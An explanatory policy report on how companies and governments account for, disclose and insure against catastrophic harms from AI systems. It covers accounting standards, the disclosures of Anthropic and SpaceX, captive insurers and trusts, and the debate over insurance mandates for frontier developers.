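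A government that covers the upper layers therefore needs a source for its estimate other than the premiums for the lower ones. Scenarios are one source, and catastrophe bonds might someday be another. A budget office that scores the promise by its expected value would need a figure for the tail. In the worked example, a promise to pay for everything above $100 billion would cost either $4 million or $126 million a year on average, yet to anyone who had seen only a handful of events, the private market below that level would look almost the same in both cases.

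## When company and government accounts record or disclose the liability

Even if a developer knew its tail exponent, it could not record the expected loss from a future catastrophe in its accounts, because accountants record a liability only after an event has created it. Governments follow much the same rule, but their exception for insurance programs matters a good deal for a public backstop.

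American companies follow ASC 450-20, a section of the accounting code maintained by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Under it, a loss is probable if it is likely, remote if the chance is slight, and reasonably possible if it falls in between. A company must accrue a loss (record the cost before paying any cash) if it had probably incurred a liability by the balance sheet date and can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note and either estimates the amount or states that it cannot. It can usually leave out remote losses.

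Companies in the European Union, Britain and many other places follow IAS 37, a standard from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). A company records a "provision" when it has a present obligation from a past event, will probably have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. The provision is the company's best estimate of the cost of settling the obligation, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy body. IAS 37 uses "contingent liability" more narrowly than most people do, to mean only obligations that stay off the balance sheet. ICAEW says companies disclose these unless the chance of paying is remote.

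| | ASC 450-20 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "probable" | Likely; no number given, though practitioners often take it to mean 70% or more | More likely than not |
| Amount recorded when only a range is known | The best estimate, or the bottom of the range if no amount is better than another | The best estimate, or the midpoint if every amount is equally likely |
| Disclosed in a note only | Losses that are reasonably possible | Obligations that miss the test for a provision, unless payment is remote |
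| Money due back from an insurer | Recorded when recovery is probable | Recorded when recovery is virtually certain |

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit over a past accident, and would most likely owe $1 billion if it lost. Under IAS 37, it would normally record about $1 billion. Under the American accounting rule, it would probably record nothing and describe the suit in a note. It would not record the expected loss of $600 million under either rule.

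When a company can estimate only a range of losses, it may record far less than it could lose. The civil penalties in California's suit against OpenAI could come to $400,000 or, in principle, $5 billion, depending on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI thought it would probably lose and had no better estimate within that range, ASC 450-20 would require it to accrue $400,000 and disclose that the cost could be about $5 billion higher. IAS 37 would require the midpoint, about $2.5 billion, only if every amount in the range were equally likely, which is hard to believe here. A company in OpenAI's position could also reasonably conclude that a loss is not probable and accrue nothing.

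The IASB is revising IAS 37, and its November 2024 draft would split the idea of a present obligation into three conditions. According to Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvements to IAS 37*, the company must have an obligation, the obligation must require it to transfer something of value, and the obligation must result from a past event. After reading the comments on the draft, the board considered adding requirements for government levies, according to a 2026 IASB staff paper. The project was still on the board's agenda at its 22–24 June meeting, according to the IASB's monthly update (2026).

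The 2024 draft would not let a developer record a provision for a future catastrophe, because it still requires a past event. But it could change when developers record payments to an industry fund. Under the existing interpretation, a company records a levy only when it carries out the activity that triggers the charge, even if it cannot realistically avoid the charge. The draft would have companies record some levies gradually as they approach the trigger.

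### Why a company cannot keep a general reserve

A developer might have a 1% chance each year of causing a harm for which it would owe $20 billion. The expected cost is $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years, and the chance of at least one such harm in those ten years is 9.6%. Yet the developer accrues nothing until the harm happens.

The main obstacle to recording a liability for a future harm is that the developer does not yet owe anybody anything, rather than that the harm is unlikely. Accountants would record nothing on 31 December for a harm they expected in March, even if its probability were 90%.

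FASB adopted this rule in 1975, and ASC 450-20 still forbids accruals for "general or unspecified business risks". The board treated a lack of insurance the same way. A company with an uninsured factory risks a fire, but it has no loss to record until one happens. Insurance companies also cannot accrue claims for future hurricanes.

The rule stops managers from using reserves to disguise their results. Otherwise, a developer that earned $3 billion in a good year could put $1 billion into a catastrophe reserve and report a profit of $2 billion. If it earned only $1 billion the next year, it could decide that the danger had receded, release the reserve and report $2 billion again. Investors would see steady profits even though earnings had fallen by two-thirds. The reserve would not ensure that victims were paid either, because it is an accounting entry and the company could already have spent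 the cash.

Still, the rule can make a developer look more profitable for going uninsured. If one developer pays an outside insurer $200 million a year and another carries the same risk itself, the uninsured developer reports $200 million more profit in every year without a disaster, although its business is riskier. A careful investor can adjust for that only if the company discloses how much insurance it has.

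Small, frequent harms are easier to accrue. The bank in the earlier example has a customer-service agent that makes about 100 costly mistakes a year, at $2,000 each. If a quarter of this year's mistakes are still undiscovered on 31 December, the bank can accrue $50,000 for those 25 mistakes, because they have already happened and it can estimate their cost from past claims. Manufacturers similarly accrue the cost of warranty repairs because some of the products they have sold are already defective.

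The warranty argument fails for the $20 billion harm. A developer could argue that the release is the past event because the dangerous flaw is already present in the model by then, but most flaws never cause a disaster, and the developer could not show that this one probably would. The same reasoning could work for refunds and service credits, where the company has a record of claims.

### From the incident to the judgment

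Once the harm has happened, the accounts can change quickly. The developer of the invented worm had $6 billion in assets and a $1 billion insurance policy. If it has no other debts and reports under American rules, its accounts might develop like this:

| Month | Event | Total liability recorded | Due from the insurer | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | The agent is on sale and has harmed nobody | nothing | nothing | $6 billion |
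| February | The worm spreads | nothing | nothing | $6 billion |
| May | Victims sue | nothing | nothing | $6 billion |
| August | The developer offers $5 billion to settle | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| November | A court orders it to pay $16 billion | $16 billion | $1 billion | minus $9 billion |

By the end of February the event has occurred, but the developer does not yet know who will sue or whether a court will hold it responsible. Even before anyone sues, it must disclose the matter if a claim is probable and a loss is reasonably possible. In May its lawyers put the chance of losing at 60%, which the company treats as reasonably possible but less than likely. It accrues nothing and discloses in a note that it could owe up to $16 billion.

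The settlement offer changes this. Accountants generally treat an offer as the minimum loss, because a company that has offered $5 billion can hardly claim that it expects to pay less. The developer therefore records a $5 billion expense and a $5 billion liability. If the insurer will probably pay, the developer also records a $1 billion asset, which reduces the net expense to $4 billion. The liability stays at $5 billion because the developer owes the victims the full amount whether or not the insurer pays.

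The victims refuse the offer and win in court, so the developer records another $11 billion in liabilities. Its net worth falls to minus $9 billion, the amount of the judgments that nobody would pay in the original example.

Under IAS 37, the 60% estimate in May would have been enough to require a provision. A provision of $16 billion, the most likely award, would have shown the developer to be insolvent six months earlier. The American developer's lenders would have had to work this out from a note to its accounts.

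The accounting also depends on when the harm occurs. If the worm had spread in January, before the company published its December accounts, the company would have described it in those accounts but recorded no loss. If the worm had spread in December and the company had settled in January, it would have recorded the settlement in its December accounts, because the harm happened before the year ended. None of these accruals would have reduced the company's tax bill immediately, since American companies can generally deduct damages of this kind only when they pay them.

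### What Anthropic and SpaceX have disclosed

The clearest real example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who alleged that it infringed their copyright in books used to train its models. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic had paid $300 million in 2025 and on 30 June 2026 carried the other $1.2 billion as a current liability, meaning one due within a year. Anthropic had therefore recorded the liability before the judge gave final approval, at a point when it had already agreed to pay and knew the amount, apart from interest.

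NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's prospectus (the document it published before selling shares) gives no total for what the company's other disputes might cost. Music publishers, including Universal, Sony and Warner Chappell, are suing it over song lyrics and compositions. Some authors left the book settlement to bring their own cases, Anthropic faces four copyright actions in Canada, and Reddit is suing over the use of its data. The lack of a total is what one would expect under the rules, since the music cases are at an early stage and the plaintiffs have not specified damages, but it means the accounts are most precise about the book dispute, which is nearly over.

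Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the book settlement. According to CSIS, Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

Anthropic now has far more of that money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, and raised $107.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public and to a group of companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The settlement was about 1% of the September figure. On paper, Anthropic could also cover the $20 billion loss from the worm, which is three times what it would take to bankrupt the hypothetical developer.

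However, none of this cash is reserved for victims. The Tech Portal also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A serious accident could drive customers away just as victims were filing claims. If the company then went bankrupt, people with court judgments against it would generally have to share what was left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Holding cash makes a developer much less likely to be judgment-proof after a moderate harm, but the developer can spend it before the harm happens.

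Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. It says it may also be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers adds that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Because of these indemnities, nobody could calculate Anthropic's worst case from its accounts.

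These warnings are easy to overinterpret. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by CBS News, notes that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they sell shares. Doing so protects them legally, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to sue over that danger later. Risk factors are also not part of the audited accounts and need not include a probability or an amount. Anthropic has told investors that it could face an uninsurable loss, but an underwriter could not use that statement to price coverage.

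SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, is a second example of disclosure under the same rules. In its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, the company acknowledges that it carries less insurance than many other companies and sometimes none, as with its satellites in orbit. It also warns there that regulators' inquiries into sexualized images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, could lead to lawsuits and liability, according to The Jerusalem Post.

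*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, some of it perhaps for complaints about Grok's images. In its first quarterly report, in August 2026, the company put the figure at $354 million, for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (quoted in MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The company faces disputes over issues including privacy, Grok's deepfakes and patents (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

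An outsider cannot tell from these totals how much SpaceX expects to pay for harm done by AI. The accrual might have fallen by $176 million because the company paid some claims, lowered its estimates for others, or both. The lack of detail helps SpaceX by preventing plaintiffs from looking up what it expects to pay in a particular case, but it also makes it harder to build up loss data for AI.

### Setting money aside anyway

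A developer that wants to prepare for a catastrophe can still do so, though it cannot treat the preparation as a loss.

The simplest way for a company to reserve for AI harms is to label part of its retained earnings (past profits not paid out to shareholders) as appropriated for them. US accounting rules allow this as long as the amount stays within shareholders' equity and the company does not charge later losses against it. The board uses the label to show shareholders that it would rather not pay the money out, but labelling does not set cash aside or earn a tax deduction, and the board can remove the label at any time.

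A captive insurer, a more serious arrangement, is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The developer pays it premiums, an insurance regulator sets rules on how much capital the captive must hold, and the captive can buy further cover from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. In the group's combined accounts, the premium cancels out because one part of the group has paid another. The captive cannot accrue a claim before the harm happens either, so the arrangement moves cash without creating an expense.

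Tax treatment depends on whose risks the captive covers. A premium is deductible only if the arrangement shifts risk to the insurer and spreads it across enough separate risks. In a 2002 ruling, the Internal Revenue Service rejected the deduction where a parent company supplied 90% of its captive's premiums, but accepted it where the parent supplied less than half and unrelated customers supplied the rest. Premiums paid to a captive that covered only one AI developer would probably not be deductible. At the 21% federal tax rate, the developer would then need about $253 million in pre-tax profit to contribute $200 million.

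The time needed to build up the captive's funds is a bigger problem than tax. If the developer put in $200 million each year, the captive would have $2 billion after ten years, plus investment income, against a possible loss of $20 billion. With a 4% return after tax, the captive would take 41 years to reach $20 billion, and the chance of the harm happening in that time is about one in three. A captive can pay for moderate losses and give a developer a reason to study its own risks, but it cannot provide much money for an early catastrophe unless the developer puts in a large sum at the start.

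A third possibility is a trust that the developer does not control. The best model is the nuclear decommissioning trust, which pays to dismantle a reactor and clean up its site after it closes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to show the money will be available, and many do so by paying into an outside trust while the plant is earning revenue. Under section 468A of the tax code, which Congress added in 1984, the owner can deduct contributions up to an amount that the IRS approves. The trust pays a flat 20% tax on its investment income and must spend its money almost entirely on decommissioning. Without this provision, the owner generally could not take the deduction until the work was done, perhaps forty years later.

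The decommissioning trust would be hard to copy for AI catastrophes. Once a reactor has run, its owner will certainly have to clean it up, so the owner records a liability from the start and engineers can estimate the cost. A trust for AI catastrophes would hold money against a liability that did not yet exist. Congress would have to create a new deduction, and somebody would have to choose a funding target without an engineer's estimate. The trust would also need a rule for returning the money if no catastrophe occurred, because a company that could deduct its contributions and withdraw them whenever it chose could use the trust to postpone tax.

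| Method | Reduces reported profit before a harm? | Sets money apart? | Tax deduction before a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriated retained earnings | No | No | No |
| Captive that insures only its parent | No, in the group's accounts | Partly | Generally no |
| Outside trust for AI harms | No, unless the company gives up the money for good | Yes | Only under a new law |
| Nuclear decommissioning trust | Yes, through the cleanup liability | Yes | Yes, within limits |
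| Policy from an outside insurer | Yes, through the premium | Yes, up to the policy limit | Generally yes |

The trust's main advantage is in bankruptcy. If a developer irrevocably placed $5 billion in a trust for people injured by its models, suppliers of chips and data centers would struggle to claim that money. For a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's, this protection might help victims more than any change in how the company describes the risk in its accounts.

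### How governments record the promise

Under SFFAS 5, one of the US government's own accounting standards, a federal agency records a contingent liability when a past event has occurred, payment is probable, and the agency can measure the amount. "Probable" generally means more likely than not, but for lawsuits it means likely, which is a stricter test. The agency discloses a reasonably possible loss in a note.

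Disaster relief falls under a separate part of SFFAS 5, which gives the example of a tornado that damages an American town. The government did not cause the damage and owes nothing until it formally accepts responsibility, usually when Congress authorizes or appropriates money. Even then, it records a liability only as particular payments become due, so implicit liabilities never appear in its accounts before the disaster. The $8 billion in relief after the worm would stay out of the accounts until after the vote, even if everyone in Washington had expected it from the first day.

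An explicit promise can appear in the accounts much earlier. SFFAS 51, the federal standard for insurance programs, applies when the government sells cover for premiums. If the agency expects claims over the remaining life of its policies to exceed the premiums it has left to earn or collect, it records the shortfall as a liability. It does this before any of those claims arise because selling the policy has already bound the government to pay. A private developer could not do the same for its own future accidents.

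In the earlier worked example, the losses above $100 billion cost $126 million a year on average under the heavier tail. Suppose the government sold one-year cover for that layer at $50 million, and its financial year ended halfway through the policy. It would then have $25 million of unearned premium and, if it used the average as its estimate, $63 million of expected claims, so it would record an additional liability of $38 million. Under the lighter tail, expected claims for the remaining six months would be only $2 million, and it would record no additional liability.

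Under SFFAS 51, if the government charged no premium, the agency would record claims only after an insured event. A free backstop would therefore look cheaper in the accounts than an underpriced one, even though it would cost taxpayers more.

IPSAS 19, an international standard for the public sector, follows IAS 37 closely. A government records a provision if it has a present obligation from a past event and will more likely than not have to pay, and it discloses other contingent liabilities unless payment is remote. The obligation can be constructive, meaning that past practice or a specific public commitment has led people to expect payment. A government that compensated victims after every AI disaster might eventually create such an expectation, but it would have nothing to record until the next disaster happened.

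Some governments publish more than accounting standards require. Australia and New Zealand, for example, include statements of fiscal risks with their budgets, which describe guarantees, lawsuits and other things that could make the forecasts wrong. Many governments publish such statements, and some may mention AI in passing, but none appears to list compensation for harm from AI systems as a separate item. In a close precedent, Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, examined the fiscal cost of a major cyberattack in its 2022 report on fiscal risks.

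Britain also has a process for deciding whether to take on a new liability. If a department wants to give a guarantee or indemnity that is novel, contentious or likely to set a precedent, and could cost £3 million or more, it must complete a Treasury checklist and get approval. The department explains why the government should bear the risk, how much it could lose, how likely that loss is, how it will limit the risk and how it would pay. It normally notifies Parliament at least 14 sitting days before making the commitment. A specialist team at UK Government Investments, the state's corporate finance arm, helps departments estimate and price these risks.

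A British backstop for AI disasters would almost certainly have to go through this process. The question about maximum loss would be hard to answer for an open-ended promise to pay for everything above a certain amount, so ministers would have a good reason to set a cap. The process does much less about implicit liabilities, because they arise from pressure on the government to pay after a catastrophe, and no department applies for approval of that in advance.

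### The case for disclosing more

Companies reasonably fear that disclosure will cost them money. If the worm's victims learned in July that the developer privately expected to pay $5 billion, they would have little reason to settle for $3 billion. FASB proposed more detailed disclosure of litigation losses in 2008 and again in 2010, but companies and lawyers objected that plaintiffs would use the information against defendants, and the board dropped the project in 2012. Under IAS 37, a company can, in extremely rare cases, withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute, provided that it describes the dispute in general terms and explains why it left the details out.

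This objection is strong against publishing the reserve for each case, but much weaker against publishing the limits and main exclusions of a developer's AI insurance. Federal court rules already require a defendant to give plaintiffs any insurance policy that might cover the judgment, so the plaintiffs who could exploit this information can get it. Investors, customers and lawmakers usually can't get it. A developer could also report how much cash it would have left after meeting the commitments due in the next year. Those figures would show roughly how large a harm the company could pay for, without revealing what it thought of any claim.

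Governments worry that disclosing a possible payment will look like a promise to make it. If a finance ministry listed $50 billion of possible compensation for AI disasters, developers and their lenders might count on that money. The International Monetary Fund has warned that publishing implicit liabilities can create moral hazard for this reason. Trout would presumably reply that people already expect a rescue, so a published estimate would add little to that expectation. He may be right about the largest disasters, but an official number could still raise expectations for smaller ones, where a government might credibly refuse to pay.

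Fear of signaling a bailout should make a government careful about how it publishes its estimates, but should not stop it from making them. A treasury can estimate the tax revenue it would lose in an AI disaster, the damage to its own systems and the cost of emergency services without mentioning compensation for companies. It could publish those figures as a scenario, much as Britain's forecaster did for cyberattacks, and keep its estimate of likely relief confidential. It could also list the explicit guarantees it has given for AI. For most governments that list would presumably be very short, and it might show lenders who had been counting on a rescue how little the government has promised.

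## Insurance mandates for AI developers

A government can require AI developers to arrange money for compensating victims before any harm occurs, even if it has not promised to compensate them itself. An insurance mandate does this by requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of liability cover, or an accepted substitute, before it may operate. Massachusetts imposed the first such rule on American drivers in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

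No law requires frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause, and none of the leading proposals in Congress would introduce such a requirement. The arguments for and against a mandate therefore rely on examples from other industries.

### The legal position in late 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body, to judge whether it was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), none of the bill's nine sections would require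 developers to hold insurance or show that they could pay for a disaster. Developers that broke the main rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the penalties would not compensate anyone the developers had harmed.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A state mandate that only required insurance would probably still be allowed, but one that also required insurers to audit developers might not be.

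Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, including federal safety standards, continuous testing, and accountability through "disclosure, oversight and consequences". Insurance is not among them, and the part-by-part summary in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* does not mention it. The framework would require an independent audit before a developer released a model. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* objects that such audits could turn into a licensing system. An insurance mandate would invite the same objection, because it would prevent developers from operating if they could not get cover.

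Other federal proposals from that autumn concentrate on testing and fault. Anthropic's draft bill would require risk testing, published safety plans and regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing an aide and a lobbyist, reported that senators were discussing requiring developers to show that they take reasonable precautions. A House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Easier lawsuits would give developers more to insure against. The competing bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

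CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign laws and finds four recurring requirements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. California's SB 813 is about verification. Weil wrote in July that it had failed for the session, but IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. According to IAPP, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the risks of new frontier models.

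Narrower mandates exist for self-driving cars. California requires a company to show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it tests them on public roads, and accepts insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. A 2018 British law requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate people hurt while the car is driving itself, after which the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A crash usually injures a handful of people, and insurers have a century of claims data, so $5 million will cover nearly any single crash. General-purpose models have no typical accident that a legislature could use to set a comparable figure.

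### What a mandate has to specify

How much an insurance mandate helps victims depends on liability law, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a state required insurance but also adopted a liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, the insurer of the worm's developer would owe victims nothing.

The legislature has to decide which developers must hold insurance. Trout would limit the duty to the few companies at the very frontier, partly because insurers study a large customer much more closely than they study thousands of small ones. A $2 billion policy would cost $150 million a year at 7.5% of the limit, the rate in the earlier premium example. For a developer that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier, that would add 4.5% to annual AI development spending of about $3.3 billion. For one that only just reached the tier below, which starts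 at $1 billion over three years, it would add 45%. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry insurance in proportion to their activity.

The law must also name the harms that the insurance has to cover. If it required only "liability insurance", insurers would exclude the failures they fear most, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological or chemical weapons, and the developer could comply with a policy that covered only routine disputes. Trout argues that the law should list these catastrophes and forbid insurers to exclude them.

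Most mandates accept substitutes for an ordinary policy. One is a surety bond, under which a financial company pays the victims and then tries to recover the money from the developer. Another is self-insurance, where the developer shows that it has enough assets to cover claims itself. A third is a policy from a captive insurer, which the developer owns. Trout would bar captives that insure only their parent, because he expects the largest developers to use them and so avoid outside judgment of their risks. This seems too strict if the main aim is to compensate victims, because cash in a trust that the developer cannot touch would serve them at least as well as a policy. But neither a captive nor a trust would have an outsider examine the developer's safety, so Trout is right if that is the aim.

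An insurer can also be unable to pay a court judgment, so the law needs a test of insurers' financial strength. Trout suggests requiring a rating of A or better from AM Best, an agency that grades insurers' finances. Without such a test, weak insurers could win customers by charging too little to cover disasters they couldn't pay for.

Finally, the law has to say what happens when an insurer withdraws. When shipowners lost their war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the passage became too great a financial risk even for owners who could find willing crews, according to CSIS. Weil would accept a similar outcome for an AI company that could not afford the premium its own practices had earned, and thinks this would steer the company away from harmful activity. Trout worries about the case where nobody will sell cover to any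 developer, and calls halting all AI development for that reason a "pyrrhic victory". A statute could suspend new training runs when one developer loses its cover, and open a fallback insurer when no insurer will cover any developer.

Suspending a developer does not recall the models it has already released. Many liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. A developer could release a model in March, lose its policy in December and face its first lawsuit the following June with no cover. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after such a release. An insurance mandate accompanying that bill would need to require cover for those five years and for long enough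 afterwards to let victims sue.

### Setting the limit too low or too high

The worm's developer had $6 billion in assets and $16 billion in damages to pay, so a $100 million precaution that cut the yearly chance of the worm from 2% to 1% would have saved it only $60 million a year. The table below replaces the developer's original $1 billion policy with a mandatory one, again priced at 7.5% of the limit. Insurers would probably refuse to sell the larger policies. The last two columns show the developer's yearly saving from the precaution, first if the insurer passes on its own expected saving and then if it charges careful and careless developers the same.

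| Minimum limit | Yearly premium | Judgments left unpaid | Yearly saving if the premium follows the risk | Yearly saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $7.5 million | $9.9 billion | $61 million | $60 million |
| $2 billion | $150 million | $8 billion | $80 million | $60 million |
| $4 billion | $300 million | $6 billion | $100 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $750 million | nothing | $160 million | $60 million |
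| $16 billion | $1.2 billion | nothing | $160 million | nothing |

A $100 million coverage limit changes almost nothing. Trout uses roughly this figure in his example of a bad mandate, and $2 billion or more in his example of a good one. Even a $2 billion limit would not make this precaution worth buying for the developer, though it would help with cheaper ones. The developer breaks even on the precaution when the limit is $4 billion, and at $10 billion victims collect everything the court awarded.

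Cover above $10 billion protects the developer's own assets and does nothing more for victims. This is harmless if the premium reflects the risk, but if it does not, a developer with $16 billion of cover has no financial reason to prevent the worm. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by making the developer pay part of every claim itself, which Weil also wants. A high limit would also reduce competition, because a $1.2 billion premium would drive out most companies smaller than the current leaders.

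### Whether insurers would make developers safer

The last two columns of the table represent two views of insurers. Weil thinks the premium would follow the risk reasonably well. His July 2026 essay starts with a conflict of interest in proposals like the FRONTIER Act, which would have developers choose and pay the organizations that check them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and competition for business pushed the agencies to be lenient. A developer would also choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it judged the developer too leniently.

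Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and so wanted honest assessments. Under Weil's proposal for AI, the government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary conduct rules, while the insurers would hire the AI experts. Policies would run for a year, and a big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer.

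This discipline could work very slowly for rare harms. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignored the risk would have an 82% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim, and its managers could have earned bonuses throughout. Fire insurers learned much faster because buildings burned down frequently.

Weil says that Congress could connect insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a simple amendment, though it would need careful drafting. The bill forbids a developer to hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and an insurer that would owe $2 billion after an accident arguably has a financial interest in the developer. The bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry. Weil argues that insurers are honest because of their financial interest, so his amendment would have to reverse part of the bill's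 approach to independence.

Trout makes a more conditional case. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, and insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections, prices and conditions more than make up for it. Trout expects this to happen under particular circumstances:

- The insurer has a few large customers. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more of an insurer's attention.
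- The policy covers catastrophes that strike outsiders. Customers already punish companies for products that often fail them, so insurers have less to add there.
- The insurer specializes in the industry, and ideally its policyholders own it.
- The insurer has no close competitors. Otherwise a rival can wait for it to make a customer safer and then offer that customer a lower price.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that preventing harm costs less than hiring lawyers to escape blame.

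American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It covers only nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants itself. Trout's wider evidence is mixed but tends to support the same conclusion. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large leaks and spills seems to have made them more careful. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. However, insurers can learn from many claims involving drivers and fuel tanks, so these results are a weak guide to how they would handle an AI catastrophe.

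Strict liability is the condition least likely to hold under current law. If a developer is liable only for negligence, courts tend to compare its conduct with normal industry practice. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry might then prefer to keep that practice undemanding. It would push the worst developer to meet the usual standard but would have little reason to raise it. If Congress mandated insurance without changing liability law, the mandate would probably improve safety less than Trout's best case suggests.

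*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites cyber insurance as evidence that AI developers' premiums would not reflect their risk. Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and how much they cost. The data insurers did have became misleading when attackers changed tactics. After a surge in ransomware claims surprised them in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

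Cyber insurers also struggled to tell good security from bad. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which missed technical details such as how a company had set up its encryption, and brokers and customers pressed them to keep assessments light. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and customers saved little by improving their security. Insurers also learned little from their own claims, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes kept details out of the record in case a plaintiff later obtained them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They would rather start with laws like California's SB 53 that make companies report incidents, which would give insurers and governments some data.

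Trout replies that his mandate would create a very different market from cyber insurance. An insurer with five customers can send engineers to each of them, and if only its coverage satisfies the law, a customer cannot threaten to leave over an intrusive inspection. This answers the complaint about questionnaires well, but the insurer would still have to work out which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Trout says that government regulators would face the same problem, and Schwarcz and Wolff largely agree, but that is a reason to have modest expectations of both insurers and regulators.

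In May 2026, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about the insurability of AI are overstated. Trout's review of how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe gives this some support. Insurers did fairly well when they knew what could go wrong, even if they did not know how likely it was. They have covered nuclear plants profitably for decades. Their failures came from events that nobody had thought to price, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

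Even if AI harms are insurable, as Abraham and Sharkey argue, Schwarcz and Wolff could still be right that insurance does little for safety. Cyber insurance is widely available, yet by their account it has done little to prevent attacks. An AI insurance mandate could similarly pay victims without making developers more careful. That compensation would still be worthwhile, but it would be a reason to base the coverage limit on victims' potential losses and to have developers pay part of every claim, so that they have an incentive to prevent harm.

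### How much cover the market sells

Four figures come up repeatedly in arguments about whether AI is insurable. They measure different things.

| Figure | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $300 million | Financial Times, October 2025 | OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks |
| More than 80% | The Information, 23 April 2026 | Share of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies that state regulators approved |
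| More than 60 | CSIS, 2026 | Property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 |
| $25 million to $50 million | CSIS, 2026 | Highest limits per customer from specialist AI insurers |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the policy, and one of them said the real amount was much lower.

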